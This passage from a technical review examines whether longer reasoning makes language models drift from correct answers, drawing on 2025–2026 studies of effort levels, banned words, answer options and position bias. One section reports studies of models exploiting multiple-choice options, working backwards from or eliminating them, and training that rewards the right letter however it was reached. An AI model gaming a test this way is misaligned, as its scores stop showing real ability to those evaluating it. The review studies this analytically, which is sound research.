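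Some versions of the task imitated a famous puzzle. One mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but the question was how many rooms there were. Models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve that instead. A second interpretation did displace the intended one here, but the researchers had designed these questions to invite that mistake. LSAT questions also have tempting wrong options, but their passages are short and usually contain little irrelevant information.

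### Results from 2026

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the natural-length test on other tasks. Longer answers were less accurate on multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes and on a mixed set of hard reasoning problems, but more accurate on questions that require several documents and on simulated customer service. When the researchers added misleading material to the prompts, longer answers were less accurate on every task. This again suggests that distraction matters, although the researchers did not set the answer lengths.

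Tests that set the amount of reasoning directly mostly show that newer models do better with more of it. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave GPT-5.4 lists of statements like "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether one person was in front of another. The lists covered between four and 1,024 people. Accuracy was 77.1% with no reasoning, 97.7% at low effort, 99.4% at medium and 99.9% at high.

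The gains became less reliable with 2,048 people. On the original wording, high effort raised accuracy from 67% to 94%. When the researchers rewrote some statements in the equivalent form "Bob is behind Amy", accuracy was 67.5% with no reasoning and 65% at high effort. At low effort it was only 53%, with about 900 tokens of reasoning for more than 2,000 statements, so those errors look more like the result of too little reasoning than too much. The puzzles have only one interpretation, so they test whether longer reasoning causes errors in general, not whether considering extra interpretations does.

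Jiang and Zhai cite an older, contrary result from a 2025 study by Chung and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 scored higher on ReClor and a later version of LogiQA when prompted to avoid logical reasoning. But GPT-3.5 predates reasoning models, and the result may reflect shortcuts in the questions more than the effect of reasoning.

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that a model solved at lower effort and failed at higher effort. They tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. On GPQA, they counted a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. At medium effort, Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, solved 21 questions it had failed at low effort, but failed five it had solved at low effort.

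The five lost questions may not be evidence of harm, because guessing can produce such losses. A model that guesses among four options has a 68% chance of getting at least one of four attempts right and a 32% chance of getting the next four all wrong, so the chance of both is 22%. If Inkling was guessing at both levels on 23 questions, that would be enough to produce five apparent losses. Chance would also produce about five apparent gains, far fewer than the 21 Inkling made.

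Losses were more common when the model acted as an agent on a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 such tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort, where it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per level. When they repeated runs on a separate set of programming tasks, reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict, so they do not treat reversals as evidence that higher effort lowers a model's chance of success.

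The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on the model. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tested scientific judgement on 66 tasks and found that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

Thinking can still lower accuracy. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on tasks involving the individual characters in a string. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% with thinking off and 81.9% with it on. The researchers suspect that thinking made the answer format less consistent on tasks the model could already do, which would mean the drop didn't come from considering too many interpretations.

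### Whether reasoning changes how a model reads the question

In the most relevant newer test, from *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), models chose which meaning a word has in a sentence. The table shows that accuracy barely changed as reasoning effort rose for four strong models, whereas it should have fallen if longer reasoning drew them away from the intended meaning.

| Model | Low effort | Highest effort tested | Change (points) |
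|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | 95.6% | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.7% | 94.6% | +0.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.2% | 91.8% | −0.4 |

The weaker GPT-5 Nano gained more than seven points between its lowest and highest scores. The losses for Grok 4.3 and Sonnet 5 are too small to support the hypothesis. Choosing the sense of one word is easier than following an argument, but it isolates the step where models should go wrong if the hypothesis is right.

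Reasoning may instead change which interpretation a model prefers. Ozeki and colleagues compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models that wrote out their steps, including pairs trained from the same base model. Where formal logic and everyday judgement conflict, the non-reasoning versions often agreed with everyday judgement more than the reasoning versions did.

Instructions only partly changed this preference. When told to use strict formal logic, the reasoning models did so almost perfectly. When told to use everyday intuition, they all shifted toward it, but two gpt-oss models still gave answers that matched formal logic about as often as everyday judgement. The study compares models with different training, so it does not show how turning on reasoning would affect a single model.

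A programming study seems to offer clearer evidence that reasoning makes models misread problems. In *IndustryCode*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 579 coding tasks from industry and classified the errors ByteDance's Doubao-1.6 made with thinking off and with it on. With thinking on, reasoning errors fell from 11.8% to 0.8%, but misread problems rose from 15.0% to 30.4%.

The researchers do not say what these percentages are based on. The six error categories add up to 43% with thinking off and 84% with it on, although the model solved slightly more tasks with thinking on (27.7%, compared with 24.4%). If the figures were shares of all tasks, with at most one error per task, the errors and successes with thinking on would add up to more than 100%. The table therefore also shows each category as a share of the classified errors in the same mode.

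| Type of error | Thinking off | Thinking on | Share of errors, off | Share of errors, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread problem | 15.0% | 30.4% | 35% | 36% |
| Faulty reasoning | 11.8% | 0.8% | 27% | 1% |
| Mixing explanation into the code | 1.9% | 29.2% | 4% | 35% |
| Invented facts or functions | 8.7% | 12.4% | 20% | 15% |
| Syntax error | 4.4% | 9.4% | 10% | 11% |
| Cut-off answer | 1.2% | 1.9% | 3% | 2% |

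Measured this way, the share of misread problems hardly changed. The large increase was in answers where the model mixed explanatory text into its code, a mistake that would not matter on a multiple-choice test.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the misreadings to "cognitive over-correction", meaning that long reasoning leads the model to apply general programming habits instead of the task's specific rules. In their example, they say the model declared an image's height as a number that cannot be negative, although the file format allows negative heights. But the code they print allows them too, so the example does not support the explanation.

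In four of the study's six pairs of thinking and non-thinking models, the thinking version solved more of the individual tasks. It solved fewer for Qwen3-Max, where accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.3%, and for Kimi K2, where it fell from 46.8% to 37.6%. The researchers published a breakdown of errors with and without thinking only for Doubao-1.6, so it is unclear whether misreading caused these two declines.

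## Suppressing second thoughts

If considering more alternatives makes a model lose the right answer, it should get more questions right when it considers fewer but otherwise reasons as before. The LSAT comparison switched off the whole thinking phase, but some experiments are more selective. Researchers have banned the words that introduce second thoughts, removed the question before the model can reread it, and chosen among several chains of thought.

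A controlled test would use multiple-choice logic questions and vary only the number of readings the model considers, keeping the token limit and the amount of checking the same. On the invented item about job applicants, only some runs could go on to the "some but not all" reading, but all of them would still work through the deduction and check it. The test would also need runs with an irrelevant restriction of similar strength, since almost any interference with a model's writing can lower accuracy. None of the studies discussed here varied the number of readings on such questions, whether by prompting, training or editing the trace. They varied words, switches or chains, mostly on mathematics.

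### Banning "wait" and "alternatively"

The first word of a reasoning step is a good guide to what the step does. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a second model sort the steps written by a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model into statements, summaries, reflections and changes of direction. Steps that began with "wait" were consistently reflections, and steps that began with "then" were usually statements. Blocking an opening word may therefore prevent some of the steps it introduces.

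In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) banned 17 words from models' output. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which determines how likely it is to choose that token. They set the banned words' logits to a large negative number, so that the model almost never chose them. The list includes "alternatively", "maybe" and "another", but also "check" and "verify", so the ban suppresses checking as well as considering alternatives. It also includes "but", "other" and "any", which are hard to avoid when reasoning about a logic question.

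The table shows how the ban changed accuracy, in percentage points. AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics competition. The researchers published no GPQA results for the first two models.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | +4.3 | −2.0 | +1.3 | |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +6.0 | −0.7 | +3.3 | |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.8 | +2.0 | −2.2 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.8 | −5.3 | −16.7 | −4.8 |
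| Qwen3-8B | −3.0 | −4.7 | −14.6 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.8 | −4.7 | −13.3 | +22.7 |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | +0.5 | −8.7 | −11.3 | −11.3 |
| 7-billion-parameter imitation of R1 | −1.0 | −8.0 | −8.7 | −8.2 |

The first three models did about as well on mathematics without the banned words, and wrote 13% to 31% less. The other five, which Wang and colleagues describe as distilled (trained to imitate a stronger model), scored 9 to 17 points lower on the hardest competition.

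On GPQA, the test most like a logic exam in format, accuracy fell for five of the six models. The sixth, Qwen3-4B, reportedly gained 22.7 points, but this is probably an error because it would put the model well above the normal score of Qwen3-32B. Guan and colleagues also found the largest apparent loss from continued reasoning on GPQA. If considering alternatives had caused much of that loss, banning the words that introduce them should have recovered some of it. But the ban may have hidden such a gain by also suppressing useful checks.

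A model can also get around a ban on words. In one trace, a model that answers questions about videos wrote the Chinese words for "any" and "another" and the Spanish word "otros" in the middle of English sentences. The multiple-choice question was how a pendulum's energy changes after a woman adds a "new item" to her experiment. Without the ban, the model considered three things the item might be, wavered between two of the five options and chose "keep same". With the ban, it described the video and chose "keep same" again without comparing the options, using 445 tokens instead of 2,119. In this case, considering several interpretations made no difference to the model's answer.

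When Ling and colleagues repeated the ban on two small imitations of R1, average accuracy did not change for one and rose by 1.4 points for the other. They capped responses at 4,096 tokens, so the ban may have helped partly by letting more responses finish.

Ding and colleagues penalised a similar list of words in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its responses on MATH-500 became roughly 1,000 tokens shorter, while its accuracy stayed about the same. They report that failures due to excessive reflection or cut-off responses fell from 86% to 37%. If these are shares of all failures, other kinds of failure must have become more common, since the model failed about as often as before. Apparently, the model could not solve most of the problems on which it had wavered, even when it wavered less.

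Some of this wavering may be little more than a verbal habit. When the researchers inserted one "wait" into each of 100 responses that contained none, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 tokens.

### Making switches rarer

A milder method discourages a model from changing its approach too soon. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* subtracted 3 from the logits of words such as "alternatively", which divides the odds of choosing such a word by about 20 (e³). The penalty applied only during the first 600 tokens of each new line of thought.

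| Model and questions | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with penalty | Switching words, normal | Switching words, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH-500 problems | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| 32-billion-parameter imitation of R1, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
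| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose every time, which supports the hypothesis better than the bans do. But larger reductions in switching did not consistently bring larger gains. The largest gain, on AIME, came with the smallest reduction in switching words. On GPQA, the penalty removed about two-thirds of the switching words, and accuracy rose by only 1.5 points.

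The researchers also prompted R1 to solve each problem "in a single thought process" and to complete every idea. This barely reduced switching, and accuracy fell slightly, to 72.4%.

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* attributes the gains from the penalty to reduced underthinking. *SmartSwitch* (2025) likewise holds that switching does harm only when it is hasty and frequent. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* reports that over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one line of thought that could have led to the right answer. Two other models made that judgement, and in a check they wrongly approved about 18% of the bad lines of thought. At that rate, a response with ten bad lines and no good ones would still have about an 86% chance of seeming to contain a good one (1 − 0.82^10, if the errors are independent). The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence that the models dropped ideas that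 could have led to the right answer.

When a model reconsiders may matter more than how often. Ling and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model choose the first token of each step for a 7-billion-parameter one, which wrote everything else. The larger model supplied only 2.9% of the text, but accuracy rose by an average of 6.2%. The larger model still prompted second thoughts, with "wait" as its second most common choice and "alternatively" among its top ten. When the researchers instead picked the opening words at random, two small models' scores fell by 3.0 and 4.3 points. They later trained a tool to choose opening words, partly on LogiQA questions, but tested it only on other subjects.

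### Taking the question away

Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, came closer to blocking late changes of interpretation. They let a 14-billion-parameter imitation of R1 reason until it first gave an answer, then deleted the question from the prompt and let it continue. The model could still see its own reasoning, including any paraphrase of the question, but not the original wording.

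| Questions | Accuracy, question kept | Accuracy, question removed | Cut in reasoning after first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters (English) | 93.8% | 93.2% | 31.1% |
| Counting letters (Chinese) | 73.4% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
| KnowLogic | 27.2% | 29.3% | 33.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 66.7% | 53.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 46.7% | 34.3% |

The two AIME gains are one and three problems out of 30. Dang and colleagues attribute the improvements mainly to traces that had been stuck repeating the same text, and repeating text is not the same as changing interpretation.

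KnowLogic is the most relevant here because it consists of multiple-choice logic questions, although more than one of the four options may be correct. Removing the question raised accuracy by only 2.1 points, and the model still got more than 70% of the questions wrong. Late rereading can therefore explain few of its errors, unless the removal corrected many wrong answers but also spoiled nearly as many right ones. The experiment is weaker evidence about early exploration because the model first gave an answer after an average of 4,922 of its 6,321 tokens, and by then it could already have considered many readings.

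### Why models reconsider

Dang and colleagues think a model reconsiders when its reasoning conflicts with a quick first guess, which they call an internal bias. To measure this conflict, they had the model answer each question 64 times without reasoning and counted how often those answers differed from its final one. R1's reasoning was 42% longer on the half of KnowLogic questions with the most disagreement than on the other half. In the cases the researchers examined in more detail, the models took about as long to reach a first answer whether or not it matched their guess, and most of the extra text came afterwards. This suggests that the difference in length wasn't simply due to hard questions causing both disagreement and long reasoning.

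To test whether the model's guess causes the extra reasoning, the researchers used training to change the guess. They first trained the model on false answers, each reworded 50 times, to the 500 letter-counting questions on which its guesses were closest to its reasoned answer. The model then used 455 tokens of reasoning and was 83.4% accurate, compared with 356 tokens and 89.5% after training on false statements about other questions. They also trained the model on true answers to the 500 questions on which its guesses were furthest from its reasoned answer. It then used 412 tokens and was 76.6% accurate, compared with 601 tokens and 67.0% after training on unrelated true statements.

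This is good evidence that a wrong first impression can prolong reasoning, at least on letter-counting questions. The effect on accuracy is harder to interpret, because a model trained on a false answer may just repeat it.

The finding suggests another explanation for traces that look like over-exploration. Suppose a model's first guess on the invented item is B. It works out that A is correct, doubts this because it conflicts with its guess, then rereads the wording and finds the "some but not all" reading. The reading would appear in the trace just before the switch to B, but the model had favoured B from the start. Blocking the reading might not help, because the model could find another reason for the same answer.

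A model can also fail to accept a correct answer that is already in its reasoning. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, inserted the complete worked solution to AIME problems into the traces of three models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tried inserting it after each line of thought in turn, usually introducing it with "Alternatively", as if the model had written it. All three models often kept reasoning for a long time afterwards, and sometimes ended with a wrong answer. On one hard problem, none of them confidently reached the right answer even with the solution in the trace.

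Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues do not give an overall rate, so their study cannot show how common this is. The result resembles one from Zhou and colleagues, whose model usually discarded a planted wrong answer. In both cases, the models seem to have relied more on their own working than on the inserted text. When Zhou and colleagues forced an answer, however, the model usually repeated the planted one. A model interrupted just after a correct solution was inserted would therefore probably have given the right answer. Its later error would then have counted as harmful overthinking, even though it had never worked out the answer itself.

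### Less exploration or better selection

Some methods raise accuracy by generating several chains of thought and choosing one answer, without making any single chain explore less. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* allows a direct comparison on AIME 2024 between penalising switches between thoughts and choosing among four responses, either by majority vote or by taking the shortest.

| Model | One response | One, with penalty | Majority of four | Shortest of four | Majority of four, with penalty |
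|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.4% | 44.1% | 43.7% | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| 32-billion-parameter imitation of R1 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 67.0% | 71.1% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.9% | 74.8% | 79.3% | 81.4% | 81.3% |

Voting helped the two stronger models considerably more than the penalty did, but it used about four times as much computation. Adding the penalty to voting helped all three models further, so selection does not account for the whole gain.

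*Does Thinking More Always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compares extending one chain of thought, using prompts such as "Wait", with taking a majority vote over several independent chains that use the same total computation. Extending the single chain raised accuracy at first and then lowered it, and the vote scored up to 20% higher. However, the prompts caused the extra second thoughts in the long chain, so the result is little evidence about those a model has on its own.

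Voting works because mistakes that vary between runs tend to cancel out. If a model chooses correctly between two options 60% of the time, a majority of five independent runs will be right about 68% of the time, even though no individual run reasons any better. If it is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to about 32%. Voting can correct occasional drift, but it reinforces a misreading that the model makes in most runs.

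Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, select while the model is still reasoning. Their method, SAGE, builds on a search that keeps several unfinished chains at once. With four chains, the search considers eight ways to continue each, scores the 32 results and keeps the best four. The score is the average log-probability of all the tokens in the chain so far:

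Φ = (1/k) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token k)]

A chain scores well if the model assigned high probability to its text throughout. On 100 MATH-500 problems, this search raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 92% and shortened its responses from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. Scoring each chain only by its latest token shortened responses further, to 2,129 tokens, but lowered accuracy to 79%. The accuracy gain therefore came from choosing better chains, not just shorter ones. Part of the gain may reflect a weak baseline, since the ordinary responses came from fully random sampling, which sometimes picks very unlikely words.

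Huang and colleagues then trained models partly on reasoning chains that SAGE had found. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 20.9% to 26.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 24.1% after the same training without SAGE. The stronger Qwen3-8B's responses to the same problems shrank by nearly half, from 18,342 tokens to 10,052, but its accuracy hardly changed, going from 67.3% to 66.6%. Removing this unnecessary reasoning therefore didn't increase the number of right answers overall.

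## What the answer options contribute

Researchers can change the answer options instead of how a model reasons, and measure the effect on its accuracy. A list of options limits where the reasoning can end, but it also lets the model test each candidate in turn. The invented item about job applicants has any number of correct answers until options are given. The model then just has to look for a case in which A is false and a case in which B is false, and it will find one only for B.

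But each wrong option also suggests an interpretation. A model that works out what would make B true will soon reach the "some but not all" reading, which it might never have considered without option B.

### Gains from seeing the options

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 sets of questions. In one version, the model saw the answer options before it reasoned. In another, it never saw them and had to answer in its own words. In a third, it saw them only after reasoning.

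Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the gap was larger for reasoning models. Guessing accounts for some of the gap. With four options, a model that gets 60% right when answering in its own words can reach 70% by guessing on the rest (0.75 × 60% + 25%). Reasoning models tended to score higher than this adjustment predicts.

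A model can also work out a wrong answer and then pick the option closest to it. Reasoning models did this in only about 23% of the cases where they answered correctly with options but incorrectly without them. Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, did it in 86% of such cases.

Most of the remaining gain seems to come from using the options during the reasoning, by working backwards from them or ruling some out. Raman and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3 models reason and answer without the options, then choose one with thinking switched off. The models scored lower this way than when they could see the options while reasoning, even when the researchers counted a question as correct if either the free answer or the later choice was right.

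Training may encourage models to answer by elimination, since it rewards the correct final letter however the model reached it. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), a study of this kind of training, found that stronger wrong options made guessing less beneficial and training more effective, even with only two options per question.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2026) give a milder account in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. In the traces they read, models did use shortcuts based on the options, but normally after they had solved the question, so the wrong options helped to confirm an answer. On a question about a turtle's speed, for example, a model noted that some of the listed speeds were "too fast" to be plausible.

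Such large gains suggest that a list of options helps reasoning models much more often than it misleads them, but a net gain can still hide some losses. Raman and colleagues checked how often a model that had reached the right answer in its own words then chose a wrong option. The rate was 4% for a 70-billion-parameter imitation of R1, 2% for a 32-billion-parameter one, 18% for a 7-billion-parameter one, and about 55% for two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4. The models had to reply at once with a single letter, so Phi-4's high rate may reflect trouble with the format more than tempting options. The models also had no chance to reason about the options, and over-exploration would occur during that reasoning.

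These findings carry over poorly to logic exams because Raman and colleagues kept only questions that make sense without answer options. For one benchmark, their filter removed questions with phrases such as "which of the following" and "what can be concluded from the passage". Most LSAT questions would fail that filter because a reader can't answer them without the options, for example when the task is to pick the option an argument best supports.

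### What a wrong letter reveals

Exam writers often design each wrong option around a particular mistake, so the option a model chose may indicate which mistake it made. For example, a model that chose B on the invented item might have taken "some" to mean "some but not all".

According to the summary of the later conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (ICML 2026), the wrong option a model chooses often gives a misleading picture of the mistake it made. A model may make an error that leads to none of the listed answers, then pick the option that looks least bad. On the invented item, it might conclude that nobody was hired on Tuesday, find no such option and pick B because B also mentions people who were not hired. Someone who saw only the letter would wrongly infer that the model had considered an extra reading of "some".

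Even when a model chooses the same wrong option in every run, its answers alone don't show whether the cause is a fixed misreading, a faulty deduction or a habit of eliminating options in a certain way. Open questions like those in *HyperLogic* avoid this problem.

Raman and colleagues also had models reason through questions before seeing a list of options in which "none of the above" sometimes replaced the correct answer. Most scored 10 to 20 points lower than with the ordinary list. When "none of the above" was correct, the 70-billion-parameter imitation of R1 chose it 58% of the time and picked a wrong option the other 42%. Some of those wrong options probably matched a wrong answer the model had already reached. In other cases, it may have reasoned its way to accepting the most plausible of the wrong options.

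### Questions that models answered better without options

Removing the options had the opposite effect on one set of questions about what characters in a story believe. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* used HiToM, a benchmark of stories in which characters move objects and sometimes deceive one another. The questions ask where an object is, where one character thinks it is, where one character thinks another thinks it is, and so on, up to four levels of belief. One sample question lists 15 containers as options. The answer is always a phrase from the story, so the researchers could easily mark responses without options.

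| Model | With options | Without options | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9% | 69.1% | +14.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 48.1% | 62.9% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 55.7% | 51.0% | −4.7 |

The researchers attribute the gains to "option matching". They report that when the reasoning models were given answer options, they often stopped working through the story step by step and looked for superficial reasons to support one option or another. Without options, the models' printed traces follow the events in order.

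Matching options resembles over-exploration, since the model considers several candidates and looks for a way to make each one fit. But a model that does this may never have worked out the right answer, rather than finding it and then abandoning it. The paper suggests that both happen, because it also says that long reasoning about beliefs often overwrites "correct initial intuitions".

The limit on output length may explain much of the result. The researchers limited most models to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and R1's errors on HiToM peaked at just that length. Many of those errors may be responses cut off before the model gave an answer. A model that has to consider 15 containers will write more and reach the limit more often, so removing the options would help even if they had never misled it. Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, which writes less and would seldom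 reach the limit, did slightly worse without options.

Another result from the study fits this explanation. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy on HiToM rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. Evidently, the model could already answer correctly by then on many questions it otherwise got wrong. But the gain could come from getting answers out of responses that would have gone unfinished, as well as from keeping the model from switching away from right answers. OpenAI's o3 also did worse with more reasoning, scoring 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. If the limit on response length included o3's hidden reasoning, higher effort would have used up more of it.

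The researchers then hid the options while a model reasoned and showed them only when it had to choose. This raised accuracy on HiToM, although the method also cut the reasoning short after too many uses of "wait". For a 32-billion-parameter imitation of R1, that cut-off alone had raised accuracy from 57.1% to 70.1%, so hiding the options may have added little.

Hiding the options did not help on two other benchmarks about beliefs and intentions, whose questions are more open. In one question, a girl called Xiao Hong smiles at her friend on the playground, and the model has to explain why. Without the options, it concluded that the smile might signal agreement to go to the park, which was not one of the choices. Seeing the options would have ruled out this plausible but unintended reading.

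Most logic exam questions are closer to this second kind. Many facts could weaken an argument, and the options show which ones the solver needs to compare. Hiding the options would probably make a model consider more irrelevant possibilities.

### More options and longer reasoning

If each wrong option leads a model to consider another reading, longer lists should produce longer traces. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that they do. Adding completely irrelevant options to easy multiple-choice questions lengthened the reasoning almost linearly, by about 42 tokens per option across five Qwen3 models. Going from four options to 12 would therefore add about 340 tokens.

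Forty-two tokens, or around 30 words, is enough to mention an option and dismiss it, but hardly enough to work out an interpretation that would make it true. A model might use more tokens on tempting options like those on the LSAT.

The longer reasoning did little harm to accuracy. The benchmark has about 330 easy questions of each type, and the table shows how many percentage points a model gained or lost by reasoning.

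| Model | Multiple choice | Number | Open-ended, short | Open-ended, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +2.2 | +4.5 | +4.7 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.8 | +2.3 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | +0.9 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.2 | +1.0 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | −1.1 | +1.6 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

On multiple-choice questions, the benefit of reasoning shrinks as the models get larger and becomes a small loss for the largest. The hypothesis predicts this direction, but the loss is only about four questions in 330. The questions were also so easy that the models had little room to improve. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that evidence of significant harm is limited. Their questions are a weak test of the hypothesis because they kept only those that another model answered as expected all eight times, which should remove most ambiguous wording.

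Similarly, when Balepur and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, the models' traces on multiple-choice questions became significantly longer, but accuracy did not generally improve.

Aggarwal and colleagues also print three traces in which a model reaches the correct answer early and then abandons it. To find them, they generated 128 responses per model and considered only questions with a statistically significant difference in performance, so these are unlikely to be isolated mistakes. None of the three questions is multiple choice.

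In the first, the model has to name the layer in the atmosphere that protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. It mentions the ozone layer almost at once, but then considers whether "layer" means one of the main atmospheric layers, reconsiders the terminology several times and answers "stratosphere". The expected answer was the ozone layer. This is a clear example of the hypothesis, because a second interpretation of a word in the question led the model away from the intended answer. A list of options that included the ozone layer but not the stratosphere would probably have prevented the error, though a list with both might have made it more likely.

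Only one of the three examples involves a new reading, even though the researchers chose them to illustrate overthinking. In the other two, the model interprets the question correctly but does not rely on the answer it recalls. Asked who sang "Thank U, Next", it names Ariana Grande several times but ends with Lady Gaga. Asked how many time zones Russia has, it recalls 11, then tries to list them and gets lower totals.

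### Preference for a position in the list

A model that has considered every option and still cannot decide may choose based on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) reports that models' choices depend more on this order as their reasoning gets longer. The study measures this dependence with a position bias score for each question. It covers 13 set-ups, including the full DeepSeek-R1, two small imitations of it, and two ordinary models prompted to write out their steps.

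According to a summary on the website NeuronFeed, longer traces were associated with more position bias in 12 of the 13 set-ups. The partial correlations, which hold other factors constant, ranged from 0.11 to 0.41, so the link is weak to moderate. The full R1's position-bias score averaged 0.019 overall and 0.071 on the quarter of questions with the longest traces.

Uncertainty could cause both the longer traces and the bias, so the researchers also cut traces at different points and had the model continue from there. For a 7-billion-parameter imitation of R1, the share of continuations that shifted to an option in a favoured position rose from 16% at the earliest cuts to 32% at the latest. This suggests the preference builds up during reasoning. But a later cut also keeps more of the original trace, and if that trace was already heading for the favoured option, the continuation would tend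 to follow it.

Position bias of this kind could easily be mistaken for over-exploration, but shuffling the options would help to distinguish them. A model that chose its answer because of a new interpretation should choose the same statement wherever it appears, while one that relies on position should tend to choose the same letter.

Other studies differ on whether reasoning makes models more sensitive to order. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters explained their reasoning before making a choice. The estimated position bias rose sharply for three of them, from 0.172 to 2.628 for Llama 3.1, and reversed direction for the fourth. By contrast, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models were less affected than others by the order of the documents they searched for an answer. The two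 results are compatible because finding a fact in documents is a different task from choosing between options.

Ku shuffled the answer options on the LSAT and found no preference for particular positions. This need not contradict *More Thinking, More Bias*, because strong models missed so few of the LSAT questions that position could have decided only a handful of answers. Ku also compared accuracy over whole sections instead of looking separately at the longest traces. In that paper, the full R1's bias was also close to zero until the researchers looked at its longest traces separately.

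## Questions with several readings or a wrong answer key

A model that drifts from the intended answer makes a mistake only if the question has such an answer and the answer is correct. Some researchers alter questions by removing a premise, using misleading grammar or adding irrelevant text, then observe how the model's reasoning changes. Others check the answer keys of existing questions.

### Missing premises

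In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models mathematics questions that have no definite answer, so the right response is to point out the missing information. A program generated 50 of them as formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" For another 300, the researchers attached the question from one school problem to the story from another, so a story about cookies might end with a question about how many pencils someone has. They also removed one necessary fact from each of 582 GSM8K problems and 58 competition problems.

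The table shows results for the GSM8K problems. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are not reasoning models.

| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, premise missing | Pointed out the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a premise was missing, and most of them pointed out the gap less often than the non-reasoning models did. R1 used "alternatively" about 17 times per incomplete question and fewer than twice per complete one. The reasoning models kept returning to the wording and guessing what the user meant. When asked only for "the value of a", R1 reasoned for thousands of tokens and answered 2.

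Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to check each step of R1's traces and found that 95.5% of the traces contained a suspicion that the question had no solution, on average at about the second step. This looks a lot like over-exploration, because the right response came up early and R1 later replaced it with guesses about the wording.

But suspecting that a question is incomplete doesn't mean R1 was ready to say so in its answer. If the researchers had interrupted it at the second step and forced a reply, it might well have given a number. The suspicion rates also cover only the incomplete questions, so some of the doubt may be a habit that R1 shows on complete questions too. R1's training rewarded it for matching a reference answer, which would do little to teach it to decline. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model learned the behaviour easily. After the researchers fine-tuned it on just 50 of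 R1's responses to the undefined formulas, it wrote much longer answers to GSM8K problems and pointed out fewer gaps.

Multiple-choice logic questions leave less room for this kind of guessing. A premise is often missing by design, but then the task is to pick it from the answer choices.

### Sentences with a misleading first reading

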